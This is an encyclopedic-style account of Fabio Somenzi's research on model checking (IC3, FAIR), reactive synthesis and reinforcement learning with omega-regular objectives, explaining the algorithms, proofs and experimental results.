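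Algorithms with better bounds were not always faster in practice. *An Incremental Approach to Model Checking Progress Properties* (2011), by Bradley, Somenzi and colleagues, compared several loop-finding methods on thirty problems with a limit of two hours each. The n log n algorithm solved 12, while a method that Somenzi, Ravi and Bloem had analysed in 2002 solved 21. That method repeatedly deletes states that cannot contribute to a suitable loop, without separating the components, and one deletion can remove a vast number of components. The n log n algorithm did badly on models with many components because it handles them one at a time.

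### From BDDs to SAT solvers

By then, much of the field had moved from BDDs to SAT solvers. In bounded model checking, a program makes k copies of the circuit's transition formula, one for each step, and uses a SAT solver to look for an error k steps long. This finds short errors quickly, but proving that a circuit has no errors requires a way to determine when k is large enough to stop. Somenzi and his student Mohammad Awedh worked on criteria for this. With another student, HoonSang Jin, he built the SAT solver CirCUs, which combines a circuit, a list of clauses and BDDs. It groups the clauses into BDDs and uses the BDDs either to solve the problem or to extract facts that shorten the search.

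Abstraction, another way to handle large circuits, is the subject of *Abstraction Refinement for Large Scale Model Checking*, a 2006 book by Somenzi, Chao Wang and Hachtel. The model checker simplifies the circuit by letting some of its memory bits take any value. If a safety property holds in the simplified circuit, it also holds in the original, which has fewer behaviours. If the property fails, the model checker tests whether the error can occur in the original. If it can't, the model checker restores the original behaviour of some of those bits and tries again.

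### IC3

Aaron Bradley, then also at Boulder, devised the algorithm that changed the field most, IC3, and published it in 2011 under the title *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*. IC3 proves safety properties, which require that the system never enter a bad state. Somenzi helped explain and extend it. The tutorial *IC3* (2011), which he wrote with Bradley, starts from ordinary induction, which proves a property P by showing that it holds in every initial state and that every step from a state satisfying P leads to another such state. This usually fails even for true properties. In the counter above, "the state is not 7" holds at the start, but state 6 satisfies it and leads to 7, so the proof has to rule out 6 as well.

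Older methods generally look for a single stronger statement that makes the induction work, such as an exact description of the reachable states. IC3 builds one from many small facts, each a clause that excludes some unreachable states. It keeps a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ contains only the initial states, and each later Fᵢ contains at least all the states reachable in i steps or fewer. The algorithm then proceeds roughly as follows:

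1. Use the SAT solver to look for a state in the latest set that leads directly to a bad state.
2. If there is one, check whether any state in the preceding set leads to it. If so, apply the same check to that predecessor. A chain that goes all the way back to an initial state is a real error.
3. If a state has no such predecessor, exclude it with a clause. Then shorten the clause as far as possible, so that it excludes many similar states too, provided the solver confirms that none of them is reachable within the relevant number of steps.
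4. When no state in the latest set leads to a bad one, start another set and carry forward every clause that still holds after a further step.
5. If two neighbouring sets become equal, stop. No step leads out of that set, and it contains the initial states and no bad ones, so the property is proved.

For the counter, F₁ begins as every state except 7. The solver finds that state 6, or 110 in binary, leads to 7. Nothing in F₁ leads to 6, so IC3 can exclude it. The clause for "not 110" is ¬b₂ ∨ ¬b₁ ∨ b₀. IC3 can drop b₀, because the shorter clause ¬b₂ ∨ ¬b₁, "the first two bits are not both 1", still holds after every step. It can't drop either remaining term, because 3 leads to 4 and 1 leads to 2. IC3 adds the clause to F₁ and carries it forward to F₂. The two sets are now equal, which completes the proof without counting from 0 to 5. Here the final set happens to be exactly the set of reachable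 states. In a large circuit it can be much bigger than the reachable set and much simpler to describe, because IC3 excludes only what the proof requires.

Somenzi and Bradley attribute the method's speed to its use of many SAT queries that are each very quick to solve, none of which involves a long unrolled copy of the circuit. They add that this makes the method easy to run in parallel. Other groups adopted it almost immediately. Een, Mishchenko and Brayton presented an efficient version, called property directed reachability, at the 2011 conference where Somenzi gave the tutorial.

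In 2013 Zyad Hassan, Bradley and Somenzi improved how IC3 shortens clauses. Sometimes a shorter clause fails only because of one state that is itself unreachable, so their method tries to exclude that state first. The developers of the model checker rIC3 later extended this technique. rIC3, which relies mainly on IC3, won the bit-level and word-level bit-vector tracks of the Hardware Model Checking Competition in 2024, more than a decade after the algorithm was published.

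### Proving that something eventually happens

IC3 alone cannot prove that an arbiter eventually grants every request. A violation of this progress property is an infinite loop. A common solution is to convert the problem into a safety problem by adding a second copy of the state variables, which stores an earlier state so that the program can detect when that state recurs. This doubles the number of state variables and requires one large proof that no bad loop exists.

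Bradley and colleagues avoided the conversion with an algorithm called FAIR. It first picks a "skeleton", a few states that together meet all the conditions an erroneous loop must satisfy. IC3 then searches for a path from an initial state to the skeleton, and for paths that join the skeleton's states in a loop. If all these paths exist, they form a real error.

If no path leads from the initial states to the skeleton, IC3's proof excludes some unreachable states. If one skeleton state s cannot reach the next one, t, the proof gives a set of states that contains s but not t and has no transitions out of it. Bradley and colleagues call the boundary of such a set a wall. A path may cross it in one direction but cannot return, so every loop lies on one side. FAIR has to choose the states of each later skeleton from the same side of every wall. When no skeleton remains, the property holds.

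Their paper illustrates this with an n-bit counter that starts at 0 and an output o that becomes 1 when the counter first reaches its maximum and stays at 1. The task is to prove that o eventually becomes 1, so an error would be a run in which o stays 0 forever. As long as o is 0, the counter never returns to 0, so its highest bit stays 1 once it becomes 1, which gives a wall. The highest bit is constant on either side of this wall, so the same argument applies to the next bit, and then to each lower bit. A loop would have to keep every bit constant, which is impossible because the counter changes at every step. A 128-bit counter has 2¹²⁸ values, but this proof needs only 129 walls. FAIR finds them with a simple extra check for single bits that can change in only one direction.

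FAIR solved 27 or 28 of the thirty problems mentioned above, depending on its settings, while no other method solved more than 21. It proved the property of the 128-bit counter in about a second, whereas every other method failed. Even with 12 bits, IC3 took 1,761 seconds after the conversion to safety. The comparison may favour FAIR somewhat, because there was no accepted set of benchmarks for progress properties and its developers wrote thirteen of the thirty problems. Those thirteen included the 32-bit and 128-bit counters, the only problems that FAIR alone solved. BDD-based methods solved the two problems that no version of FAIR could. On one of them, FAIR spent its time proving that suspicious loops were unreachable, and Bradley and colleagues suggested combining it with a separate analysis of the reachable states.

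FAIR also proved more progress properties than any other entrant at the 2011 Hardware Model Checking Competition. The FAIR paper won the best-paper award at that year's conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design (FMCAD, 2011). The conference accepted 26 of 72 submissions, according to Bjesse and Slobodová (2011) in *Proceedings of the 11th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer Aided Design*.

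In *Incremental, Inductive CTL Model Checking* (2012), Hassan, Bradley and Somenzi extended the approach to CTL. For each part of a formula, their algorithm keeps one set that includes every state where that part holds and another that includes only such states. It narrows the gap between the two sets until it can decide whether the whole formula holds. From 2012 to 2015, Somenzi was a co-principal investigator on two grants for work on IC3 and its extensions, together worth just over $1 million.

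### Generating a correct controller

Somenzi also worked on reactive synthesis, in which a program generates a design from its requirements, whereas model checking starts from a finished design. From 2008 to 2013 he published four papers on reactive synthesis with his student Saqib Sohail, one of them also with Ravi.

They treated the problem as a game. In the arbiter example, the environment chooses the requests and the controller answers with grants. The controller wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies every requirement. A strategy that wins whatever the environment does is a correct design. If no such strategy exists, no controller can meet the requirements.

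The automata are harder to use here than in model checking, because a Büchi automaton may guess what will happen later, while a controller has to act before it knows. Synthesis methods therefore often convert the requirements into automata that never guess, which can be far larger. Sohail and Somenzi's two-stage algorithm reduces the work by solving the safety requirements first. For the arbiter, the first stage removes every move that would grant both requests at once. The second stage searches the remaining moves for a strategy that eventually grants every request. Automata that guess caused problems again when Somenzi and his co-authors began using them to generate rewards for a learning agent, which faces random events instead of an opponent.

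## Reinforcement learning with objectives written in logic

Somenzi came to machine learning through control problems that he studied with Ashutosh Trivedi, a colleague at Boulder. Their first joint papers were about multi-mode systems, in which a controller can switch at any time among a few modes, each of which changes some real-valued quantities at constant rates. For example, a robot that can drive only north-east or north-west can reach a point due north by alternating. *The Reach-Avoid Problem for Constant-Rate Multi-Mode Systems* (Krishna, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) is about when such a system can reach a target without entering a forbidden region. Trivedi and others had already solved the problem for open, convex safe regions, in which the straight line between two safe points is always safe. For other shapes, Krishna and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide every case,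 and gave an algorithm that works under extra assumptions. In papers of 2016 and 2018, Somenzi, Trivedi and Behrouz Touri also studied reaching a target with probability 1 in multi-mode systems with random behaviour.

Reaching a target became central again when Somenzi and Trivedi turned to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) presented the first sound method for turning any omega-regular objective into rewards for an agent that does not know how its environment behaves. Somenzi, Trivedi and the doctoral student Mateo Perez wrote the paper with Ernst Moritz Hahn, Sven Schewe and Dominik Wojtczak, then all at the University of Liverpool. The six names are listed alphabetically, so their order does not indicate who did what. The paper appeared at the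 TACAS conference in 2019. Somenzi lists a $500,000 National Science Foundation award for the project, from 2020 to 2024, on which he was a co-principal investigator.

### Why the obvious rewards fail

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent chooses actions, and each state and action determine the probability of every possible next state. Hahn and colleagues use an MDP with four cells arranged in a square. In each cell the agent can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The starting cell's neighbour in the row is labelled g₀, its neighbour in the column g₁, and the remaining cell b. The objective is to eventually stay forever in g₀, or forever in g₁, without ever entering b. In LTL this is (F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b. The best strategy is to go once and then rest, which succeeds with probability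 1 because the first move always leads to g₀ or g₁.

If the agent had the full model, it could compute this strategy. In reinforcement learning, it has only the transitions it observes and the rewards it receives. A model-based learner first estimates the transition probabilities from these observations. A model-free learner skips that step and so needs much less memory. Q-learning, a classic model-free method, stores an estimate of future reward for each pair of state and action. After every step, it moves the estimate for the state and action just used slightly towards the sum of the reward received and the best estimate for the next state.

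Q-learning needs a reward at each step, but whether a run meets an omega-regular objective depends on the whole infinite run. As in model checking, an automaton can move in step with the system and track its history. In this combination, called the product, the agent sees both the MDP's state and the automaton's.

Early attempts used Rabin automata, which can recognise every omega-regular objective without guessing. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run that, for at least one pair, takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. In 2014 Sadigh and co-authors proposed a separate reward function for each pair, which penalises every transition in B and rewards every transition in G. They claimed that if some strategy succeeds with probability 1, then the rewards for one of the pairs will lead the agent to such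 a strategy.

The four-cell grid is a counterexample. Its automaton has two pairs, one for settling in g₀ and one for settling in g₁. With the rewards for the first pair, the agent gains nothing by resting in g₁, so it goes again. If p = ½, it then returns to the start with probability ½ and enters b with probability ½. Let v be its overall chance of settling in g₀. Then v = ½ + ½ · ½ · v, so v = ⅔. By symmetry, the rewards for the second pair also lead to a success probability of ⅔, even though another strategy always succeeds.

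Rewarding accepting transitions can fail even with a single pair, because the strategy that takes them most often may not be the one most likely to meet the objective. Suppose one strategy always takes an accepting transition every ten steps. Another has a 50% chance of taking one at every step and a 50% chance of never taking any. The second strategy earns more on average, 0.5 per step compared with 0.1, but it fails the objective half the time, while the first always meets it.

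These examples left open whether some other choice of rewards could make Rabin automata work. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) proved that none can unless the automaton gets extra memory. In one of the paper's examples, a Rabin automaton with a single state recognises the requirement "from some point on only a, or from some point on only b". Rewards based on this automaton can only assign one amount to each a and another to each b. If a earns at least as much as b, then alternating a and b forever, which violates the requirement, earns at least as much on average as repeating b forever, which meets it. An agent that has to choose between those two sequences therefore has no reason to pick the one that meets the requirement.

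### Paying the agent once

The 2018 paper used limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead. Such an automaton has two parts: the first has no accepting transitions, and in the second the automaton never has a choice of moves. In the version Hahn and colleagues use, the automaton only guesses when and where to cross from the first part to the second. In the arbiter example, the automaton for F G ¬r₂ crosses when it guesses that client 2 has made its last request. It then takes an accepting transition at every step until another request from client 2 proves the guess wrong.

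In the product, the guess becomes an extra action for the agent. With a general Büchi automaton, guessing correctly could require foresight that the agent lacks, as in reactive synthesis. Hahn, Schewe and three others had shown in 2015 how to build limit-deterministic automata that avoid this problem. The 2018 paper calls such automata "suitable". With a suitable automaton, the best success probability in the product equals the best in the original MDP, and the agent can achieve it with a positional strategy, one that always takes the same action in the same combined state.

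The rewards then work as follows:

1. Form the product of the MDP and a suitable automaton.
2. Add a new state, the sink, which the agent can never leave. Choose a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1.
3. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, send it to the sink with probability 1 − ζ. Otherwise let it continue as before.
4. Reward the agent for reaching the sink and for nothing else.

A run that keeps taking accepting transitions eventually reaches the sink. It earns the reward only once, so taking those transitions more often brings no advantage. The agent's expected reward is its probability of reaching the sink, which ordinary Q-learning can maximise.

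A run can also reach the sink by mistake, if it takes a few accepting transitions early on and none later. The proof shows that a high ζ makes this error harmless. For a positional strategy, let a be the probability that it meets the objective in the product and p(ζ) the probability that it reaches the sink. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the original product settles into a set of states that it never leaves. Then

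a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

The first inequality holds because a successful run takes infinitely many accepting transitions, and its chance of avoiding the sink after k of them is ζᵏ, which shrinks to 0. For the second, a run that takes k accepting transitions before it settles has a 1 − ζᵏ chance of reaching the sink on the way, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Averaged over all runs, this chance is at most (1 − ζ)f. After settling, only successful runs can still reach the sink, because only they settle where accepting transitions recur.

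Because there are only finitely many positional strategies, there is a gap δ between the best success probability and the next best. If ζ is chosen so that (1 − ζ)f is less than δ for every strategy, a non-optimal strategy reaches the sink with a probability below the best value of a, while an optimal one reaches it with at least that probability. Maximising the reward therefore gives an optimal strategy. If some strategy succeeds with probability 1, every ζ works in theory, because only strategies that always succeed can reach the sink with probability 1.

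The drawback of a high ζ is that it makes rewards rarer. The table shows both effects. The middle column is for a strategy whose true value is 0 because it takes 20 accepting transitions and then none.

| ζ | False value after 20 accepting transitions | Average number of accepting transitions before a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

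Hahn and colleagues tested this effect on a model called "deferred", in which the agent makes one choice, between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions all along it but ends where there are none. The second has none until it reaches a region where they recur forever. For each value of ζ, they averaged five runs of Q-learning, each with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. At low values of ζ, Q-learning gave both choices the same estimated value, so the strategy picked one at random and succeeded half the time. As ζ rose, the success probability jumped to 1. The estimated value of the first chain, the wrong choice, kept falling and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999. In theory every ζ works for this model, but at low ζ the values of the two choices are too close for the learner's estimates to separate.

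A model checker confirmed that the method also found the correct success probability on all 21 models in the paper, which included grid worlds, a traffic network and an arbiter. The models had between 3 and 122 states and the automata had at most 25, so the tests provide little evidence of how the method scales.

### Mungojerrie

The group implemented the method in a program named Mungojerrie, after one of T. S. Eliot's cats. The program was also a goal of the National Science Foundation project. According to the award text on Grantome, a site that republishes grant records, the project's practical results would be measured by the success of an open-source tool for translating observations into rewards.

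*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool of the same name that connects a learner to a model checker. The user supplies a model and an objective, written either as an automaton or as an LTL formula that external programs translate into one. The learner receives only states and rewards. After learning ends, the tool builds the Markov chain that results from the learned strategy and computes the strategy's exact probability of success. This calculation requires the full model, so the tool is a way to test reward schemes before anyone uses them on an unknown system.

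In one example, a gambler starts with 5 units and makes fair bets of up to 3 units. She wants to reach 7, but gives up if her wealth falls to 1 a second time. The learned strategy never lets her wealth fall to 1 and succeeds with probability 5/7. No strategy can do better, because fair bets leave her expected wealth at 5.

Another experiment showed that two automata for the same objective can differ greatly in how well an agent learns from them. The objective was "from some point on always x, or y infinitely often". The first automaton let the agent commit too early to the "always x" half after a long stretch of x, and the second was less vulnerable to this. The test model had 108 decision points, and long stretches of x or y could be misleading. Q-learning with the second automaton reliably needed no more than 2,000 episodes to find a strategy that always succeeded. With the first, it usually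 found one that succeeded half the time. The theory guarantees the same optimum for both, so the choice of automaton affects only how easily the agent finds it.

### Tasks that never restart

Somenzi and his co-authors later extended the approach to games against an opponent, continuous state spaces, several agents and lists of objectives in order of priority. Milad Kazemi, Perez, Somenzi, Sadegh Soudjani, Trivedi and Alvaro Velasquez (2025) also developed a method for agents that learn over a single uninterrupted run, in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. The method drops the assumption that the agent can return to the start after each episode, which is unrealistic for a system that has to keep running, such as an industrial plant. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in March 2026.

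The method covers absolute liveness objectives, which can still be met after any earlier mistake. These include "visit the charger infinitely often" but not "never enter the forbidden cell". The method also requires an MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Even then, the product of the MDP and the automaton may contain dead ends, because a wrong guess can leave the automaton stuck. Kazemi and colleagues therefore let the agent reset the automaton, but not the environment, for a penalty. Accepting transitions give a reward of 1.

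The penalty for resetting must be high enough that a strategy that resets forever is never optimal. For example, if every positional strategy that keeps resetting does so in at least 1% of its steps, a penalty above 100 makes its average reward negative. A strategy that stops resetting earns at least 0. The best positional strategy therefore resets only finitely often, and if the objective is achievable at all, this strategy achieves it with probability 1. This would not hold for strategies with unlimited memory, which could reset less and less often and earn just as much without achieving the objective. In the experiments, the method reliably found optimal strategies in continuing tasks, including some where earlier methods failed because of dead ends in the product.

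Kazemi and colleagues also show how to maximise an ordinary reward among the strategies that meet the logical objective. For example, if the agent earns 1 per step away from the charger, it should visit the charger more and more rarely but never stop visiting it. This requires unlimited memory, but a finite-memory strategy can come arbitrarily close to the best reward.

### What a learner can guarantee

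Even if a reward scheme has the right optimum, the agent may take an unknown length of time to find it. The usual standard for a guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. The algorithm must return a strategy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

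Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that this is possible only for LTL formulas that can be decided true or false within a fixed number of steps, such as "a now and at the next step". "Eventually reach the goal" is not one of them. Suppose a state has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p and the other to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Always choosing the first action succeeds with probability 1, but the agent can't know which action that is until it has left the state at least once. Yang and colleagues show that it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

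They also ran existing algorithms, including the one from the 2018 paper, and found that all of them needed more samples as the transition probabilities became less favourable. This is compatible with the theorem about ζ, which identifies the best strategy but does not limit how long it takes to learn.

Knowing more about the environment is one way around the result. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) gave an algorithm with a PAC guarantee for all omega-regular objectives, provided the user also supplies the ε-recurrence time T. This is the number of steps within which an agent following any positional strategy will, with probability at least 1 − ε, visit every state of some inescapable set twice. At that point, the finite run already shows how the infinite run will behave. In the example above, T grows as p shrinks,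 so it reflects what makes the problem hard.

The algorithm is model-based. It treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it led to certain success, which encourages the agent to explore. As samples accumulate, it replaces these assumptions with observed frequencies. It stops when its current strategy can no longer lead to an insufficiently tested action within T steps. The number of samples it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of states and the cube of T, at most.

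The guarantee requires many samples even for a tiny problem. In a grid world whose product had 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 71 million samples for each combination of state and action. The program took about 40 minutes. The theorem guaranteed only a success probability within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best, but every run found an optimal strategy, and Perez and colleagues concluded that the bound may be much larger than necessary. A greater difficulty in practice is that users rarely know T. They can calculate an upper limit from the smallest transition probability, but they may not know that probability either, and the limit can grow exponentially with the number of states.

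Another option is to change the logic. In 2023 Somenzi, Perez and Trivedi worked with Rajeev Alur and two others on a discounted form of LTL. Discounting makes an objective less sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, but Perez and colleagues acknowledge that it also significantly changes what the formulas mean.

The choice of ζ remains a weakness too. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, object that the reward translation is faithful only when ζ is above a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so no one can certify a value in advance. The proof supports this, because the threshold depends on δ and f, which are unknown to the agent. The objection matters less when some strategy succeeds with probability 1, as in 19 of the 21 models in the 2018 paper, since every ζ then works in theory. The penalty for a reset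 in the average-reward method is hard to choose for a similar reason, because a safe value depends on how often strategies reset in an unknown environment.

Chang and Bansal's algorithm, Quasar, needs no such parameter. It is a form of Q-learning without discounting that directly learns the probability of reaching a target, and it converges to the optimum with probability 1. It assumes that the agent cannot continue forever without reaching a final state. In other MDPs, each region where the agent could stay forever must first be merged into a single state, which requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Quasar guarantees success only in the limit, so the result of Yang and colleagues still applies to it.

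### The case for compiling objectives

Somenzi has argued in print that people should write objectives in a formal language and let a program produce the rewards. In the Mungojerrie paper, Hahn and colleagues compare designing rewards by hand to programming in assembly language, the low-level code that compilers now generate. They argue that designers can easily make mistakes when translating their intentions into numbers, and that "compiling" a formal objective into rewards avoids this step.

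Somenzi and Trivedi had made a similar case in a 2019 workshop paper. They pointed out that people without specialist training often have to work out both requirements and rewards under severe time pressure. They called for a rigorous, logic-based method for both tasks in safety-critical systems. In their PAC paper, Perez and colleagues add that rewards that fail to capture the designer's intent can teach an agent unintended behaviour.

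A correct translation ensures that the rewards match the formula, but the designer must still ensure that the formula expresses what they want. The grid-world objective, for instance, sets no deadline, so an agent that waits a million steps before settling in a good cell would satisfy it. Somenzi's curriculum vitae lists no papers since 2007 about AI governance or AI risk in general.
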